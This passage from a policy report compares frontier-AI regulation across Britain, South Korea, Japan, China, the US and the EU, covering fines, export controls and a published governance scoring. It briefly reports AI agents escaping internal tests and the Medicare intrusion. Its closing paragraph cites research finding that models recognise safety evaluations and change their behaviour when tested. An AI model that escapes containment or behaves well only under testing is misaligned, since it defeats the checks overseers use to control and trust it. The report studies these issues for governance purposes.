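On 12 October the UK's AI minister went further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, pointed out that the announcement included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

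### A clause in the cyber bill

Part of that criticism was out of date within a week. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an AI amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

Commentators disagree about how much the clause does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusing. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith worries that developers will keep their models out of Britain. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the bill addresses little of the problem. He describes a power to gather information when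 an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and notes that companies would not have to report near misses. Miller's company monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules.

Both may be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers but impose few duties until they use those powers. This clause is the closest Britain has come to keeping the 2024 promise, but developers' duties will depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

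Some members of the House of Lords wanted further measures. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed giving statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and that Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government resisted. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government gave the institute another £120 million in October. The money pays for more and better testing, but the institute still needs developers' consent to test their models.

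On 18 November the Commons business committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could order independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit a release.

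On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to the growing concern with four "guardrails", including human control of AI and independent checks on how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes them as aims for an international agreement, which Burnham hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the meantime, he has "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. An international agreement could cover American and Chinese developers that Britain would struggle to control through its own law. But it would take time, and Britain could require the same conduct at home without waiting.

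### South Korea's duties and small fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American state laws. The accompanying decree sets this threshold and adds further criteria. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

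The act goes further than California by requiring companies to reduce risks, but its penalties are small. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the act allows fines for only three kinds of breach: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the act requires one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that neglects Article 32 can therefore be fined only if the ministry finds the breach and orders a correction, and the developer refuses to comply.

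When the act took effect, the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year and would investigate only serious cases. Under that plan, no company would pay a fine before late January 2027, but the duties have applied since January 2026. In Hart's terms, developers already have an obligation, although they have little to fear from ignoring it.

The grace period matters less than the size of the fine. A frontier developer could easily pay $20,000, so the act's force comes from the ministry's power to order a company to correct a breach or stop. Whether a large foreign developer would obey such an order depends on how much it values its Korean customers and its reputation, and the grace period has delayed any test of this.

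### Japan's duty to cooperate

In February 2024 a project team of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law that would have put duties on the developers of designated advanced models, backed by penalties. The government instead chose the AI Promotion Act, which is mainly about research, skills and the use of AI. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September.

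The act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalties for those that don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice.

Japanese officials have long relied on informal guidance, and companies often follow it because they deal with the same ministry year after year. An investigation can also embarrass a company and make a stricter law more likely. But Japan's general law on administrative procedure forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining guidance, so a developer that refuses should be safe from reprisal. The ADM+S Centre says Japan opted for "voluntary guidance", which describes the effect accurately, although the guidance now rests on a statute.

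The government did not break a promise of its own by leaving out the penalties, because the draft that included them came from a party team. The act still shows why we can't assume that an AI law requires companies to do anything.

### What China's approval process checks

China's rules bind companies much more firmly. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August and cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, its provider must assess its security and file it with the regulator before launch. Officials can refuse the filing, so the process works much like licensing.

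Under the regulator's technical standard for the assessment, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also prepares questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The standard groups the risks into five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copying protected works, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where accuracy matters most.

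These tests cover content and consumer protection, so a model that can break into a bank's network could still pass them. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have covered agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's internal tests. A separate Chinese framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

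China has enforced its rules. The Cyberspace Administration counted 346 filed services by the end of March 2025, and that June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Under the measures it can warn a provider, order a correction or suspend the service, and other Chinese laws allow fines.

China has retreated from stricter plans too. The April 2023 draft of the measures would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and leaves out those fines. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 also included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan omitted it.

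| | Earlier promise or draft | Instrument | In effect | Highest penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Voluntary standard and guidance | Since September 2024 | None | None |
| United Kingdom | Binding rules for the most powerful models, 2024 | Clause in the cyber bill | Depends on secondary legislation | Not yet settled | None |
| South Korea | The act itself, passed in 2024 | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | About $20,000 | No fines for at least a year |
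| Japan | Party draft with penalties, 2024 | AI Promotion Act | September 2025 | None | Investigation and advice |
| China | Stricter draft of the measures, 2023 | Interim Measures | August 2023 | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Filings and removals |

### Why governments held back

Ministers in both Australia and Britain cited existing law as their formal reason. Australia's reason is hard to accept as it stands, because the government had called the same legal framework unfit for purpose only 15 months earlier. The Productivity Commission gave its advice in between, and a government may change its mind on new advice. But the commission's main concern was that new rules could hold back innovation, which is a reason to tolerate gaps in existing law but doesn't show that the law has no gaps.

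Fear of losing investment is probably the more important reason. Even when he promised mandatory standards in July 2026, Albanese said trying to legislate for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. Britain has a similar worry about access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The figures suggest regulation delays or prevents some releases. But Britain had no frontier law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, and the AI Act can explain at most part of the EU's 11 percent.

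South Korea, also a mid-sized country that wants AI investment, passed a law. This weakens the claim that only countries with very large markets can risk regulating frontier developers, but South Korea's fines are too low to show how developers would react to an expensive rule.

Trade pressure is harder to document because governments rarely admit to it. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that British ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Trump's public attacks on EU fines give other governments a reason to be careful. The timing is consistent with trade pressure, but Britain also had domestic reasons to wait, including a long dispute over AI and copyright.

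### Whether waiting was reasonable

The best defence of postponement is that nobody knew in 2024 what to regulate. Narayan's September statement cites AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A detailed rule written before then might have addressed the wrong danger. The ten Australian guardrails partly support this argument. As listed, none required anyone to tell the government about a security incident, so enacting them would probably not have made OpenAI report the Medicare intrusion any sooner.

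A legislature that doesn't know how dangerous AI models are should hesitate to fix a limit on their capabilities. But that uncertainty makes it more useful to require companies to report incidents and let officials test their models, because those duties produce the missing information. Britain built one of the best testing institutes in the world but let developers decide whether to give it access to their models, a choice that the fast pace of the technology doesn't explain.

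Narayan's statement also weakens the argument from uncertainty. Narayan concludes in it that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents. If so, the government already knew of precautions that worked, and a law could have required developers to take them. Some may be recent, since the official advice on AI agents dates only from August, but isolating a test system from the internet is an old idea.

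A government can defend a postponement more easily if it says what it is waiting for and until when. The EU pointed to late technical standards and set new dates. South Korea put its duties into force and delayed only the fines, so companies could practise complying while officials learned. Australia's December plan set no date for returning to the guardrails, and in January 2026 Britain would not discuss a timetable, so outsiders can't tell whether either government has delayed its promise or dropped it.

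Governments that wait for an incident can also end up legislating in a hurry. The British government introduced its AI clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected this to leave about one day for real scrutiny. According to Miller, when the MP Chi Onwurah later asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

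## The tests applied to nine instruments

Of the nine instruments in the table, only the European Union's set of duties for models with systemic risk is a binding safety rule. Four others have or had legal force, but the export controls on Anthropic were an order to a single company, section 5 of the FTC Act is mainly about honesty, and the two state laws are mainly about reporting. The remaining four put no legal duty on developers. The answers describe the position in early December 2026, except those for the export controls, which ended on 30 June.

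| Instrument | Legal authority | Duty or aim | Could an outsider call a breach? | Can the company change it or leave? | Outside check | Consequence | Can officials ignore it? | Reduce or report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Aim | Sometimes | Yes | None | Criticism | Nothing to enforce | Both | Voluntary commitment |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Promise | Sometimes | Yes | Auditor the company hires | Criticism | Nothing to enforce | Reduce | Voluntary commitment |
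| Early-access framework, June 2026 | Order to officials only | Invitation | No, the terms are secret | Yes | Government review | None stated | Yes | Review before release | Voluntary arrangement |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Export law, disputed | Duty | Officials could | No | Commerce Department | Export-law penalties | Yes | Reduce | Binding order, not a rule |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Statute | Duty | Yes, if a claim is specific | Only its own promises | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines | Yes | Neither, mostly | Binding honesty rule |
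| California's SB 53 | Statute | Duty | Partly | Its framework | Attorney general, without inspections | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes | Report, and follow its own plan | Binding reporting rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | Duty | Partly | Its framework | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | Report, and follow its own plan | Binding reporting rule from January 2027 |
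| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Statute | Duty | Yes, by a vague standard | No | AI Office, which can test models | Up to 3% of turnover; limits on sale | Yes, by not acting | Reduce | Binding safety rule, not yet enforced |
| UK's promised bill | None | Aim | No text exists | Nothing to change | None | None | Yes | Unknown | No rule |

The accord's language is firmer than that of 2023, when companies wrote about what they intended to do. According to the text in The Western Journal, the 2026 signatories "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. This firmer language does not create legal authority. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023, and they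 broke no law by not signing this time.

Officials can decline to enforce any of the binding instruments, but suspending a duty is harder under some than others. California's attorney general can ignore a violation of SB 53 but can't exempt a developer from the act. European legislators had to pass a new regulation to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and they gave their reasons in its recitals, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. The US Commerce Department needed only letters to impose, loosen and end the controls on Anthropic. One letter, in late June, lifted the licence requirement for Mythos only for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

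### What a fine is worth

The expected penalty for a breach is the chance that officials discover and punish it, multiplied by the fine. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and is about to release a model that will add 10 percent, or $5 billion a year. Finishing a required safety test would delay the release by a week and cost about $96 million in revenue.

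| | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Expected penalty at a 50% chance | Revenue lost in a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $96 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $750 million | $96 million |

The revenue is a round number, about the size of the unaudited figures the press has reported for the largest private developers. The two probabilities and the 10 percent are assumptions.

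On these numbers, a single fine under SB 53 would not make the test worth running, even if the developer were certain to pay it. For the fines to make the test worth running, California would have to prove about 96 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, or about 192 if the chance of punishment were 50 percent.

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The higher figure would have made little difference, since half of $10 million is only about 5 percent of the cost of the delay. The bigger weakness is that the fine is a fixed sum, so it has the least effect on the largest developers. On the same assumptions, a week's delay would cost about $1 million, roughly the maximum fine, for a developer with $500 million in revenue, which is just below the size at which SB 53's penalties begin.

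The expected cost of the EU's maximum fine exceeds the cost of a week's delay if the chance of paying the fine is above 6.4 percent. The AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so if the developer's revenue had doubled since then, the maximum would be $750 million and the break-even chance about 13 percent. If the test took four weeks instead of one, the delay would cost about $385 million, and the break-even chance at the original maximum fine would be about 26 percent.

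The chance of paying a fine is the chance that officials discover a breach multiplied by the chance that they then fine it. If the Commission discovered half of all breaches and fined a fifth of those, the overall chance would be 10 percent. Discovery is difficult. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

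The arithmetic leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and orders to withdraw a model, all of which give a developer more reason to comply. It also treats the week's revenue as lost, although some customers would just buy a week later. But a delay might let a rival release first and win customers for good. None of these factors is likely to close a gap as large as SB 53's, although some could matter for the EU fine.

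### A law that mostly requires reports

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so it acts as a safety rule for developers that neglect them. But developers can rewrite their frameworks, and for those that do, SB 53 is only a reporting rule.

Even the reporting duty is narrower than in earlier versions of the bill. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that result in harm.

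The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve in advance a range of changes to a medical device's software after the device goes on sale, and a change outside that range triggers a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six AI governance regimes, suggests a similar system for frontier developers' safety policies. A developer could improve a test without asking anyone, but it would need approval to drop one. Officials would also need the power to reject a weak first policy, because otherwise the developer would have little to comply with.

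### A severe order with no rule behind it

The export controls on Anthropic were the harshest restraint of the nine instruments. For the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, losing its new model for 18 days would cost about $250 million, or 250 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

The legal authority for the export controls on AI models was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

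Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for applying these powers to every foreign person. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

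No other agency had to agree to the controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

The export controls do quite well on the eight questions because none of them covers whether an instrument treats everyone in the same position alike. The controls fall short of a rule because they named one company's models and gave other developers no criteria to follow. According to Mayer Brown, the department could fix this by identifying the technical features that worry its officials and then publishing a control in a temporary category of the export list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

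### A strong law that nobody has enforced

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which is a reason to doubt how much the rules restrain developers. Developers still have an obligation, in Hart's sense, to follow them.

The open letter summarised by Uuk asks the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from testing models to fines and removal from the market. If officials confirmed a serious breach and then did nothing, developers would have good reason to think a fine less likely. On the assumptions above, skipping the week's test would become profitable only if they put the chance of a fine below 6.4 percent.

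### Which answers would change a verdict

One changed answer would alter the verdict on six of the nine instruments.

| Instrument | What would have to change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access framework | Officials punish a developer for declining a review | De facto requirement |
| Export controls on Anthropic | A court finds that the department lacked authority | Unlawful order |
| FTC Act, section 5 | A court accepts that releasing a dangerous model is an unfair practice | Binding safety rule |
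| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Officials must approve any weakening of a framework | Binding safety rule, as strict as the framework |
| EU duties | The Court of Justice decides that documenting a risk is enough to "mitigate" it | Binding reporting rule |

The change to section 5 would be the most far-reaching, because the FTC could then act against a dangerous release anywhere in the United States without a new statute. It is also one of the least likely, because there is no agreed standard for how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The ruling on the EU's duties is unlikely too, because the Act makes documenting tests a separate duty from reducing the risk.

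One change would not be enough for the 2023 commitments, the accord or the UK's promised bill. Even if a government inspector checked every signatory of the accord, a company could still leave without breaking the law. Congress could turn the accord's steps into a statute, but that would change the answers to several tests at once, including those on legal authority, duty and withdrawal.

### A published scoring of AI governance

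Rost's comparison is a useful check because it starts from different questions. It rates six regimes on six dimensions from political theory:

- legitimacy, or whether the people bound by decisions get reasons they could accept
- accountability, or whether an independent body can get information, demand explanations and impose consequences
- corrigibility, or whether someone outside can correct or halt the AI system
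- non-domination, or whether affected people can contest decisions
- subsidiarity, or whether authority lies at the right level of government
- resilience, or whether the arrangement can survive the failure of one part

Each of the 36 ratings is "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". Rost publishes the indicators for every level and flags three ratings as borderline, so readers can see where they disagree. But he made all the ratings alone, using his own framework, and he heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. He presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

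His sample only partly overlaps with the nine instruments. He groups the 2023 White House commitments with the Seoul commitments and companies' own safety policies, and rates the group "failing" on four dimensions and "strained" on the other two. These ratings fit the verdict here. He notes that SB 53 covers reporting and gives nobody authority over deployment, which is the main reason for calling it a reporting rule. For Britain, he rates the AI Security Institute instead of the missing bill, and finds that the institute cannot require changes to a model or block its release.

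The disagreement is over the EU. Rost rates the AI Act "strained" on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, and "adequate" on the rest, although its duties for systemic-risk models are the only binding safety rule in the table. Most of the difference comes from the scope and timing of his assessment. He assessed the whole Act, and much of his evidence concerns high-risk systems. Companies often assess these systems themselves, and national authorities do much of the enforcement. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both required authorities. The Commission itself enforces the duties for systemic-risk models, a power it gained in August 2026, after the period his evidence covers.

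The rest of the difference comes from the questions. A rule can bind a developer firmly while giving the people it protects little say, and only Rost's framework would count that as a weakness. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, which may help with accountability, but these channels do not by themselves let anyone force the Office to act on a complaint.

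One of Rost's comparisons is hard to accept. He rates corrigibility as "failing" for the British institute but only "strained" for voluntary commitments, because developers can correct their own models. The developers whose models the institute tests can do that too. Rost concedes that another reviewer could rate the voluntary commitments as "failing" too. That rating would be more consistent, since neither arrangement lets an outsider stop a release.

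His comparison also shows that the eight questions cover who checks a developer but not whether the check can work. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80 percent accuracy, and he reports that these models change their behaviour when they detect a test. The AI Office can demand access to a model and run its own tests, but a dangerous model that behaves well only during testing could still pass them.
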